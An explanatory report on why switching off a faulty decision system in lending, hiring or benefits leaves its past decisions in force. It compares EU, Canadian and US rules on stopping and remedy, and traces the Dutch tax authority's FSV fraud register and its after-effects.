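# Undoing the Decisions of a Stopped AI System in Hiring, Lending and Benefits

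## What stopping a decision system does and does not do

Banks, employers and public agencies use *decision-support systems* to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. The term covers software that scores, ranks, flags or recommends, as well as software that makes the decision itself. When one of these systems turns out to be faulty, a common response is to switch it off, but the rejections, rankings and debts it has already produced stay in force. Undoing them is a separate task with its own methods, costs and limits.

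### From a score to its consequences

Ruth Adler, an invented applicant, is a home carer who asks her bank for €9,000 to replace her car. She changed employers in the spring, and the bank's software counts her few months of pay at the new job as a whole year's income. It gives her a score of 540, but the bank lends only at 600 or above. Two days later a loan officer looks at the score and refuses her. Ruth borrows elsewhere at 19% instead of the bank's 8%, which will cost her about €1,700 more in interest over three years. She has no car for two weeks and loses a client. The bank keeps the refusal on file and, four months later, refuses her an overdraft partly because of it.

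The score of 540 is the *output*, which is what the system produced. The refusal is the *decision*, the official act that the bank based on the score. The expensive loan, the lost client and the missing overdraft are *effects*, one of which resulted from a further decision.

In practice, a system's output can be hard to separate from the decision based on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process becomes in effect automated when staff accept a recommendation mainly because a machine made it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, shows the usual arrangement, in which officers saw a score and then decided for themselves. They admitted high scorers more often, but that alone does not prove that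 the scores influenced them, since a strong file would earn both a high score and a place. The distinction between output and decision still matters when undoing decisions, because correcting Ruth's score does not reverse the decision to refuse her.

### Six things the bank can do

The bank discovers the income fault in the system's fortieth week of use, having refused Ruth in the fifth. It can respond in several ways, which leave her in very different positions.

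| Term | What the bank does | What changes for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends or pauses the system, so that it produces no new outputs | Nothing. The refusal stands and she goes on paying 19% |
| Rollback | Restores a technical record or system to an earlier state, for instance by deleting the 540 or reinstalling last year's software | Her file looks cleaner, but she still has no loan from the bank |
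| Re-decision | Decides her old application again, with corrected data, a corrected rule or a human reviewer | She gets a fresh answer, which may again be no |
| Reversal | Replaces the refusal with an approval and removes its effects as far as possible: clears the entry, looks again at the overdraft, lends at 8% | She can pay off the dear loan and stop losing money |
| Compensation | Gives money or another benefit for losses that reversal cannot remove | She recovers the extra interest already paid, and perhaps the income from the lost client |
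| Remediation | Carries out the whole effort: tracing, notice, re-decision, correction of records, repayment and compensation | She learns of the fault without having to discover it herself |

Rollback and reversal are easy to confuse because people call both "undo". Researchers who study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending messages or making payments, have had to distinguish them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, treats restoring a stored fact and undoing a payment as separate problems, and finds that rollback of any kind is the field's least developed capability. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, since cancelling a command does nothing about data that someone has already copied. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of a deleted public message that its readers still remember.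 None of the three concerns bank loans, but Ruth's case is similar, because the bank can delete the 540 in a second without ending her payments to the other lender.

Re-deciding an application may not change the outcome. With the correct income, Ruth might score 590, still below the bank's threshold. The bank would then have handled her application badly but reached the same answer as a proper process. It owes her a correct decision either way, but what else it owes her depends heavily on whether the error changed the outcome.

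Even a full reversal with compensation may leave some harm unrepaired. Wong and Rieder (2025), in *When Algorithms Fail*, argue that neither switching a system off nor reversing its decisions fully addresses the harm. They call for "moral repair", which adds a finding of who was responsible, an admission, an apology and an assurance that the fault will not recur. Their argument is ethical, and they offer no measure of how much these additions restore. It seems right within those limits, but an apology would be worth little to Ruth if she received it instead of her €1,700.

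### Why a stop works for a machine

The emergency stop comes from machinery, where it does most of what people want it to do. The European Union's Machinery Regulation calls for a device that allows people to avert "actual or impending danger". In BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the British edition of the international standard on emergency stops, the function must avert or reduce a hazard and start with a single human action. An earlier edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), adds that the operator should not have to think about the effects before pressing the button. That is sound advice for a circular saw, which injures by moving. Once the blade stops, it will not injure anyone else, so hesitating can only make things worse.

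Machinery engineers do not rely on a stop alone. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines on which a stop would not lessen the risk, and it treats the stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. The 2006 standard also forbids any stop that would impair the means of releasing trapped people. Halting the rollers and freeing the worker's arm are separate operations, and the designer has to provide for both. Likewise, switching off the bank's software does not undo the decision it made about Ruth.

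Lawmakers have since extended the stop button to software, most visibly in the EU's AI Act. It works less well there because a decision outlasts the process that made it. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) coined the title phrase for what remains after an organisation withdraws an algorithm. They distinguish an algorithm's "lifetime", when it is in use, from its "afterlife", and argue that harm in the afterlife is harder to detect because the algorithm is no longer there to draw attention to it. Their evidence comes from 47 interviews with students and teachers in Bangladesh about school exam grades, so it shows how such effects arise but not how common they are. They still regard stopping an algorithm as a good first step.

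### The stock and the flow

In this invented example, the bank's system handles 2,000 applications a week, and 3% of its decisions, or 60 a week, are refusals that should have been approvals. The bank finds the fault after 40 weeks.

If a system makes *n* decisions a week with an error rate of *e*, and the problem is discovered after *T* weeks, the system has made *n* × *e* × *T* wrong decisions by the day it is stopped. Here that is 2,000 × 0.03 × 40 = 2,400. Stopping the system prevents 60 new wrong decisions each week but does not correct the 2,400 already made. It takes another 40 weeks for the stop to prevent as many wrong decisions as it left in place.

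The stock of wrong decisions also continues to cause harm after the stop. If a benefits agency had the same figures and each wrong refusal cost a family €100 a week, the 2,400 families would still lose €240,000 a week in total. Running the system for one more week would have added 60 families and €6,000 to that weekly loss. The stop is clearly worthwhile, but on the day the agency makes it, the existing stock is forty times as large as what another week would have added.

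Under the formula, halving *T* to 20 weeks halves the stock of wrong decisions to 1,200, so speed of discovery matters a great deal. The EDPS similarly considers human oversight most consequential while an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. Large agencies commonly save resources by checking a sample of finished cases, but by design that check comes after the output has taken effect. The 2,400 wrong decisions are also mixed in with the rest of the 80,000 the bank has made in 40 weeks, and nobody has marked them.

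Organisations can also overlook a middle group of cases, which the system has scored but officers have not yet decided. Ruth's officer acted two days after the score appeared. At that pace, about 800 scores are awaiting a decision when the bank switches the system off, and some 24 of them will lead to wrong refusals. Stopping the system prevents new scores but does not withdraw those already in the queue, so the bank must separately tell its officers to hold them.

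*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, some hand-coded and others based on machine learning. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems. In most cases where an organisation had already used the system, the researchers found no sign that it reconsidered past decisions. As far as they could tell, no employer went back to the résumés that its software had rejected. The researchers relied on public sources and chose well-documented cases, so they may have missed reviews that companies did not make public.

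*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a larger count. It classified the responses to 1,060 reported AI incidents using a language model, whose response labels matched human ones 87% of the time. Only 15% of incidents led to any remedy, a category that includes fines paid to regulators. People received compensation in 6% of incidents, and the owner discontinued the product or feature in 4%. Many of the incidents involve chatbots or faked images, where there is no official decision to replace, so these percentages are a rough guide at best for lending or benefits. The study's list of response types is more informative. The researchers drew its ten types from what organisations had done, and none of them is deciding past cases again.

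### What a stop gains and what it costs

Stopping the system keeps it from affecting more people and gives the bank's analysts time to work out what went wrong. While it runs, the fault harms new people every week, and the analysts are under pressure to patch it quickly. A temporary stop can serve this purpose, as when Australia paused the cancellation of some unemployment payments.

Stopping a system can also preserve evidence. If engineers keep adjusting a live system, the version that refused Ruth may soon be gone. But a careless shutdown destroys evidence too. *Shut down the AI system*, a statement in the Australian government's AI standard, requires agencies to keep all records related to a retired system and also to wipe the servers that ran it. Staff can do both only if they copy the scores, the input data and the software version before they wipe anything.

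Stopping the system also creates delays, because applications keep coming. If the bank's officers can handle 500 a week by hand, the queue grows by 1,500 a week and reaches 15,000 people after ten weeks. The faulty system would have judged nearly all of them correctly. For someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent, a late approval can do as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The same officers are also the obvious people to re-decide the 80,000 past applications, which would take them more than three years at 500 a week. A playbook from NIST, the US standards agency, which myctrl.tools reproduces, therefore recommends that organisations prepare for a system's removal with set protocols and, where suitable, a backup system.

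Officers deciding manually also make mistakes. If they wrongly refuse 1% of applicants, the bank still makes 20 wrong refusals a week, so stopping the software prevents a net 40. If they wrongly refuse 4%, the bank makes 80 wrong refusals a week, and applicants were better off with the faulty software. Human judgment does not guarantee fairer decisions. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals, set in hiring and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. An organisation that stops a system should measure the error rate of whatever replaces it. The case for stopping is weaker where the fault is small and the backlog would be long.

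### Rules, scores and language models

Decision-support systems come in three broad types, and only two of them involve AI in the usual sense.

*Rule-based automation* applies conditions that people wrote down, such as "refuse if monthly income is below €1,500". It does not learn from data, and a faulty rule makes the same error for everyone with the same facts. Many of the best-documented cases of mass error, especially in benefits, involve rules of this kind and no machine learning.

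*Statistical scoring* estimates something about a person, such as the chance of repaying a loan, from patterns in past cases. Its errors affect some people more than others and are harder to see in any single file. There may be no single right score to go back to. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* used two equally plausible models, which sometimes disagreed about the same applicant. A bank that re-decides Ruth's case with a new model will have to defend its choice of model as well as its data.

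*Language-model screening* is the newest type. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, reads a CV or a letter and writes a summary, a rating or a recommendation. Such models have billions of parameters, and even experts struggle to explain a particular answer. Running the model again may not help, because a model on a shared commercial service can respond differently to the same text on another day. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later* (2026), concludes that the organisation must store the output it used, because only that output affected anyone.

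The problem of standing decisions arises with all three types of system because it begins after the software has finished. The error in Ruth's case could have been a wrong divisor in a rule, bad data in a scoring model or a language model's misreading of her payslip, and the officer would have sent her the same letter. The problem would also arise without software: *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Alfano, 2023) defines recourse as the "systematic capacity to reverse unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies". The type of system does change the work of finding the people affected. If the bank kept its data, it can run a corrected rule over all 80,000 applications and list those whose result differs. A second run of a language model, however, may not reproduce the answer it gave when Ruth applied.

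## What laws and standards require after a stop

Some rules on automated decisions give staff the power to stop a system, some let them override a single output, and others require the company to correct the system. Fewer rules offer a remedy to people the system has already affected. Ruth would still be paying 19% even if her bank installed a stop button, let its officers ignore the score and fixed the income calculation.

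Recent AI laws set detailed rules for stopping, overriding and correcting AI systems. Remedies for decisions a system has already made come mostly from older privacy and administrative law, and are usually available only to people who ask for them.

### Stopping and overriding under the EU's AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act concern *high-risk* systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and assessing eligibility for public benefits. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Ruth's bank is a deployer, and also a provider if it built the software itself.

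Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation, and to halt the system in a "safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

The word "reverse" in Article 14 applies to Ruth's score, not to the refusal. The article requires that someone be able to reverse a score, but doesn't specify when they must do so. It requires effective oversight only while the system is in use, so it doesn't oblige the bank to keep a way of going back to old scores after the shutdown.

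The Act does not define "safe state". For a scoring system, a sensible reading would require the bank to hold back the 800 or so scores still awaiting a decision, but the wording allows other readings. Even a broad reading would not cover a refusal made in week five.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though police, migration and border authorities may be exempt. The Act requires no equivalent check for loans, jobs or benefits.

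### Correcting or withdrawing the system

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while a recall also covers copies that deployers already have.

Article 26(5) is the equivalent duty for deployers. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes it as a duty to inform others of a risk and suspend use of the system. For Ruth's bank, this is the actual duty to stop. Article 26 also sets a minimum period for keeping the system's logs.

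If the companies do not act, a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices unsafe products, can force them to. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires an authority that finds a breach to give the company no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to do so, the authority must restrict or ban the system. The restriction or ban counts as justified unless the Commission or another country's authority objects within three months.

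These duties are firm and have short deadlines, but they all concern the system. A provider that fixes the income calculation has brought its product into line with the Act, even if the bank does nothing for the 2,400 people it wrongly refused.

The duties to pass on information have the same gap, since none of them requires anyone to tell Ruth. Providers must inform distributors, deployers and importers, and must also inform the authorities where there is a risk. Deployers must inform the provider and the authority, and the authority must inform the Commission and other member states if the problem crosses borders.

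### Whether the Act reopens past decisions

On a plain reading, no provision of the Act requires anyone to reopen past decisions after a system is withdrawn. A lawyer could try to argue otherwise from Article 79, which requires "all appropriate corrective actions" and covers risks to fundamental rights. The lawyer would argue that the risk continues while a wrongful refusal of benefits is still in force, so the corrective actions should cover that refusal.

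The text gives this argument little support. It requires corrective action to bring the AI system into compliance, and it lists withdrawal and recall as alternatives. The operator must take corrective action for "all the AI systems concerned" that it has supplied in the EU. The drafters evidently considered how far a correction should spread, and they extended it to every copy of the software but did not mention the people the software had judged.

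The Act gives an affected person the right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The deployer has to answer but does not have to make the decision again.

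An explanation can still lead to a remedy. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's Sozialministerium, notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Ruth might learn from hers that the bank had her income wrong. But she would have to suspect a problem first, and so would each of the other 2,399.

An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because EU privacy law already contains a similar right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers should also have a right to react to AI-based decisions, which is closer to what Ruth needs.

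### Where the Act requires or weighs reversibility

The Act requires outcomes to be reversible, but only in experiments. Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. One condition, as worded in *Article 60*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, is that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* lists others, including the authority's approval of a testing plan and a six-month limit, which the provider can extend once by another six months.

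If Ruth had applied during such a test, the provider could have run the test only if her refusal was reversible. Oddly, this condition no longer applies once the same software is in regular use, although the system then makes far more decisions over a far longer time. Legislators probably see testing as an unproven risk and assume that the Act's other requirements have brought the risk of regular use under control. A fault that goes unnoticed for 40 weeks shows that this assumption is weak.

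Even in testing, the protection is limited. Outcomes must be reversible, but the condition does not specify who must reverse them or when. Participants can withdraw consent and ask for their data to be deleted, but withdrawing does not affect what the testers have already done.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extends real-world testing to AI in products such as vehicles, aircraft and machinery. It applies seven of Article 60's conditions to these tests but omits the reversibility condition without giving a reason. Perhaps the drafters saw that some actions, such as a car's emergency braking, cannot be reversed.

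Reversibility is also a factor in Article 7, which governs how the European Commission adds new uses to the high-risk list. The Commission considers how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. A wrongful benefit refusal could therefore count as hard to reverse even if the agency could repay the money the next day.

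That cautious rule makes a high-risk label more likely, but the label only triggers the general duties on high-risk systems, none of which requires reversible outcomes. The same list of factors includes whether existing EU law already offers effective redress, other than claims for damages. The Act thus relies on other laws to repair the harm.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules, including Articles 7, 14, 20 and 26, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review confirms that the postponement covers employment and credit assessment. In December 2026, a European bank can therefore run a scoring system that has no stop button without breaching the AI Act.

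Systems in use before the new date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs its software in November 2027 and never redesigns it could stay outside them indefinitely. This also creates an awkward incentive to patch a faulty system rather than redesign it, because a thorough redesign could bring an old system under the Act, while a small patch probably would not. Systems intended for public authorities, including benefits agencies, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

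*Article 79* and *Article 86*, pages of an unofficial edition of the EU AI Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, both give 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Article 79 allows an authority to act against a system that breaches the Act, but the high-risk requirements do not apply to credit-scoring systems until December 2027. Before then, an authority could act against such a system mainly for breaching the Act's bans or its transparency rules.

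Article 86 has a similar problem because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. It is still unsettled whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The Act's dates are irrelevant to much of the automation behind the best-known benefits scandals, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a benefits program that divides a year's income by the wrong number would normally fall outside it.

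### Correcting data and contesting decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers rule-based software as well as AI. It offers Ruth more than the AI Act does, though each right it grants is narrower than it first appears.

Article 16 lets her have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay, which covers the wrong income figure. The score is harder to correct, because the bank could argue that 540 was an accurate record of what its software calculated. Article 19 then requires the bank to pass the correction on to everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the bank had shared her income with another lender, that lender would receive the right figure but would not have to reconsider any decision it had based on the wrong one.

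Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Where national law authorises the automation, as is common in benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards, which Article 22 does not list.

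In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The ruling weakens the argument Ruth's bank would make, that a loan officer refused her. The bank lends only at 600 or above, so the officer had little left to decide. A bank whose officers regularly departed from the score would have a stronger defence.

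If Ruth contests a decision, she gets a human review, which may end in the same refusal. She can separately claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if a breach of the regulation caused her loss, but she must show both the breach and the damage.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, even if nobody has asked them to. A bank that discovers a fault in its income calculation therefore has to correct the figures it still holds for everyone, including people who never complained. This is the closest that EU-wide rules on data and AI come to a duty to look for those affected, but it covers only the data, not the decisions made with it. It is also unclear whether the bank must pass these corrections on to others who received the data, since Article 19 refers to corrections under Article 16, which are made at a person's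 request.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making builds reversibility into the rules from the start. It binds federal departments that use automation to make or support administrative decisions, and it covers rule-based systems. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns it to one of four impact levels:

| Level | Likely effects of the decision |
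|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual |

The directive requires more safeguards at higher levels. At Levels I and II, departments may fully automate decisions, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The directive also requires departments to monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision. It does not expressly require a department that finds a fault to decide its old cases again.

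Grading systems this way puts human attention where mistakes would be hardest to repair. But a department sets the level in advance, and the level does not change when a mistake is discovered late and has become difficult to reverse. On the day the bank refused Ruth's loan, her case would have looked like Level II at most, since the bank could have approved the loan the next morning. By week 40 the refusal was harder to reverse, because she had signed an expensive contract, lost a client and failed to get an overdraft.

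### US federal and state rules

The White House budget office set the main federal rules in its April 2025 memo M-25-21. They apply to agencies that use *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them, unless they obtain a waiver. These practices include offering affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

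The current memo's duty to stop is stronger than any that currently applies to lending or hiring software under the AI Act, but the remedy again depends on an appeal. The 2024 memo it replaced also required agencies to notify people whom certain systems had negatively affected. The current memo's minimum practices include no separate notice requirement, and people who do not know that AI contributed to a refusal are less likely to appeal. Neither memo covers private banks or employers.

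NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation. It recommends assigning responsibility for overriding, disengaging or deactivating systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use. It also recommends communicating errors to affected communities and following a documented process for recovering from them. An organisation could reasonably treat a review of past decisions as part of that recovery, but the framework would also allow it to treat recovery as getting the software running again.

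Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, is narrower. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes its focus as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the law covers financial services, resembles US credit-reporting law, and prevents developers and deployers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims.

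Under the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act, an "adverse outcome" includes a materially worse price or other term as well as reduced access to a service, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A borrower whose loan was approved at a materially higher interest rate because of a faulty score would therefore have had an adverse outcome.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Colorado's new AI law covers only decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so nobody can use it to challenge a refusal from 2026. That date is uncertain because the state attorney general must first write detailed rules and the AI company xAI has challenged the law in court. LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that a court order had suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for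 an injunction.

### The rules compared

| Instrument | Duty to stop | Duty towards past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a non-compliant system; deployer suspends a risky one (both from December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits) | None to reopen them; an explanation on request |
| GDPR | No stop button, but a regulator can order an organisation to stop processing data | Correct inaccurate data; human review of a solely automated decision if the person contests it |
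| Canada's directive | Departments monitor outcomes; no fixed trigger for stopping | Tell people how to challenge a decision |
| US memo M-25-21 | Agencies stop high-impact uses that miss the minimum practices, unless waived | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Prepare to disengage or deactivate systems | Communicate errors to affected communities and recover from them |
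| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not among its main requirements | Human review, for decisions made from 2027 |

None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to find everyone affected by a fault and decide their cases again. National administrative law may add such a duty, and it also governs whether a faulty decision remains valid.

### A right to contest and a duty to search

The right-hand column lists mainly individual rights. Under a right to contest, the affected person must act first, which means noticing the problem, knowing that a remedy exists and having time to pursue it. A duty to search would put that burden on the operator, which already knows about the fault and holds the files.

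Suppose that Ruth's bank refused 24,000 of the 80,000 applications, including the 2,400 it should have approved. If 5% of refused applicants contest, and the rate is the same for right and wrong refusals, the bank receives 1,200 requests for review, about 120 of them from people it wrongly refused. Even if the reviewers catch all of those errors, 2,280 wrong refusals remain. If the wrongly refused were five times as likely to contest, 1,800 of them would still have no remedy.

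The people who contest a decision are also unlikely to be representative of everyone affected. Someone with a union, a lawyer in the family or free time can do so more easily than a home carer with no car. A remedy that depends on complaints can therefore leave out the people who most needed the loan or the benefit.

A search is best at finding an error that repeats across many files. Re-running the refusals with a corrected income calculation would find Ruth, but not an applicant whose employer reported the wrong salary, since the new calculation would use the same wrong figure. Only the applicant can point that out, through an individual challenge that brings in facts the files never contained.

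Searching also costs money and requires processing the data of thousands of people who received the right answer. A cheaper alternative is a duty to notify, under which the bank would write to all 24,000 refused applicants, describe the fault and offer a review. Applicants could then use their right to contest, because they would know they had a reason to. Some would still ignore the letter, and the bank could reach only those whose records and addresses it had kept.

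## How outputs keep having effects after the system is off

Ruth's bank has switched off its scoring software, but her score of 540 can still affect her. Staff may have copied it into other files. Later decisions may rely on the refusal, as the one about her overdraft did. Loan officers who saw the software's scores for 40 weeks may keep judging people like her as the software did. The bank may also train a replacement on its old decisions.

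Some of the most detailed evidence on copied records and later decisions comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority kept a register of fraud signals, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), and switched it off on 27 February 2020. Investigators have since traced where its entries went and how staff used them.

### A register of suspicions

The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), examined the register in *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)*. Entries came from anonymous tips, the police, municipalities and the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithms. By 2020 the register held half a million signals about at least 244,273 people, most of whom did not know they were in it.

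FSV stored flags that staff could consult when they checked a tax return, assessed a benefit claim or collected a debt, but it made no decisions itself. In *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren*, the consultancy PwC (2021) studied the entries made by the department for private taxpayers. It traced 58% of them to search rules that picked out unusual tax returns, such as those with high deductions for the stated income. An analyst then decided whether to suspect fraud. The process that PwC describes used no machine learning.

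Many entries were unreliable. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, staff sometimes labelled a person a fraudster without a proper investigation. When an investigation cleared someone, staff often failed to record the result, so the suspicion stayed on file. The department for private taxpayers entered 114,978 people between 2014 and 2019 and removed all the entries for only 345 of them.

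### Copies outside the register

Staff could export entries from FSV to a spreadsheet, and switching FSV off did not affect the spreadsheets they had already made. PwC found hundreds of these files on the department's shared drives. There was a folder for each week of 2015 and 2016, nearly always containing several files with the same layout as an FSV export. The files were still there during PwC's research, which it published 22 months after the switch-off.

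PwC did not investigate who had received the files, and the tax authority could not have found out from its own records. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority kept no log of who viewed, changed or exported an entry. Some employees without access to FSV read its contents in spreadsheets from colleagues. The tax authority's attempt to restrict access in May 2019 was also flawed, because it only changed the internal link to the application.

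Other traces were smaller and harder to find. PwC estimated that debt-collection staff had mentioned FSV in the free-text notes of their own software for about 4,600 people. Deleting the FSV register leaves these notes in place and makes them harder to challenge, because a colleague who reads one later can no longer look up the basis for the suspicion.

The tax authority's suspicions about people had already remained on record after one earlier shutdown, in many cases without the reasons behind them. FSV's predecessor, Dagboek PIT, held records on about 162,000 people when the authority switched it off in 2013. Written answers in the vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), a record from parliament's finance committee, show that about 150,000 of those people ended up in FSV, but not all the information about them did. When the authority later had to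 explain to people why they were in FSV, it could tell some 28,000 of them only that their entry came from Dagboek PIT. It eventually found a further reason for at least 5,900 of them.

Information also left the tax authority. Belastingdienst's *Uitleg van onderzoek naar gevolgen FSV-registratie*, the authority's guide to its own investigation, lists the employee insurance agency, the state pension and child-benefit office and municipalities among the bodies whose correspondence mentioned FSV entries. PwC searched about 300,000 emails from 18 mailboxes to find such cases. The authority then asked the recipients to check how they had used the information, and they reported no consequences for anyone, according to the vaste commissie voor Financiën record. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check covered only disclosures found in those mailboxes, and each recipient was judging its own conduct.

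### Decisions that relied on a mark

The entries did the most damage in debt collection. Staff could tick a box marked "1x1" to send a case to a collections team that specialised in suspected fraud. The mark was a request to look closely at the case, but some collections staff took it as proof of fraud.

That misreading mattered because the tax authority refused relief to people who had run up a debt intentionally or through gross negligence. Everyone else could normally pay what they could afford for up to 12 months and have the rest written off. They could also ask the authority to join a *debt settlement*, an out-of-court arrangement in which creditors accept part of what they are owed and cancel the rest.

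To measure the effects, PwC examined a sample of 480 registrations and extrapolated the results to all 114,978 people.

| Finding | People | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Had a 1x1 mark | 45,442 | Count from the authority's files |
| Asked for a write-off or debt settlement after registration | About 5,000 | Estimate |
| Had a 1x1 mark and met with a refusal, without any finding of intent or gross negligence | About 3,900 | Estimate |
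| Had a 1x1 mark and met with a refusal on a different, later debt | About 4,800 | Estimate |
| Had a 1x1 mark and could not get a payment plan for a benefits debt | About 100 | Estimate |

The refusals on later debts show most clearly how one output can affect a series of decisions. A suspicion about one year's tax return could count against someone who fell behind years later for an unrelated reason.

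PwC warned that other reasons may have caused or contributed to the refusals, but it thought 3,900 refusals among 5,000 requests were too many to be a coincidence. The 3,900 figure is a rough estimate. In a simple random sample, it would correspond to about 16 of the 480 files, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2,400 to 6,100. PwC used a stratified sample, so its exact margins differ.

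A high refusal rate among people with a fraud mark is also weak evidence that the mark caused the refusals, unless people without one were refused less often. A later inquiry found another cause, described in the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2024), the explanatory memorandum to a law on redress. From March 2015 the collections office automatically rejected debt-settlement requests from anyone who owed more than a set amount, which was €3,000 at first and €10,000 by June. This rule accounted for about 90% of the wrongful refusals. The government puts the total at about 7,700, which would leave only about 770 for fraud marks, FSV entries and findings of intent or gross negligence combined.

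The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because PwC also counted refusals to write off part of a tax debt. Still, the gap suggests that the mark alone decided fewer cases than PwC's estimates seem to imply. Someone with a 1x1 mark and a €12,000 debt might have been refused even without the mark, because of the debt. A counterfactual test that removed only the mark would then show no harm, although both grounds for refusal were improper.

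PwC's estimates concern people registered between 2014 and 2019, so they show how far the marks reached, not how many refusals came after the switch-off. The tax authority's own check looks for effects on all 270,000 people in FSV, but under its Belastingdienst guide, only decisions made by 27 February 2020 count. The check would miss a decision made in the summer of 2020 by a collections officer who relied on an old note about FSV. The separate scheme for debt settlements does cover wrongful refusals up to March 2021.

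### Suspicions that renewed themselves

An investigation could also put a taxpayer under "intensive supervision" by attaching a code to their file. The code lasted six tax years by default. Each year it pulled the person's return out of automatic processing for an analyst to review, and if the analyst still saw a risk and sent questions, staff made a new entry in FSV.

PwC found that for 5,608 people, an FSV entry had led to a code that led to another FSV entry. Someone reading the file could mistake these for separate grounds for suspicion when they all came from one. PwC saw no direct harm from the repeated entries but warned that they could distort any risk model that used them.

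The codes were in the tax-assessment system, so switching off FSV did not in itself remove them. Staff should have lifted the code once they accepted a return without changes. In about 7,400 cases they did not, although PwC could not rule out that some of these people had given new cause for concern. For the simplest type of return, supervision raised average processing time from 62 days to 223.

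In the files PwC reviewed, the FSV register appeared to play no part in the department's conclusions about whether a tax return was correct. The largest effects came after a signal had left the department that recorded it. A box marked "fraud", ticked for 38,835 people, shows why. The department for private taxpayers used it for cases under investigation, while the benefits department could use it where it had found intent or gross negligence. More than 4,200 employees could read the entries, and many of them could not tell which meaning applied.

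### Redress six years on

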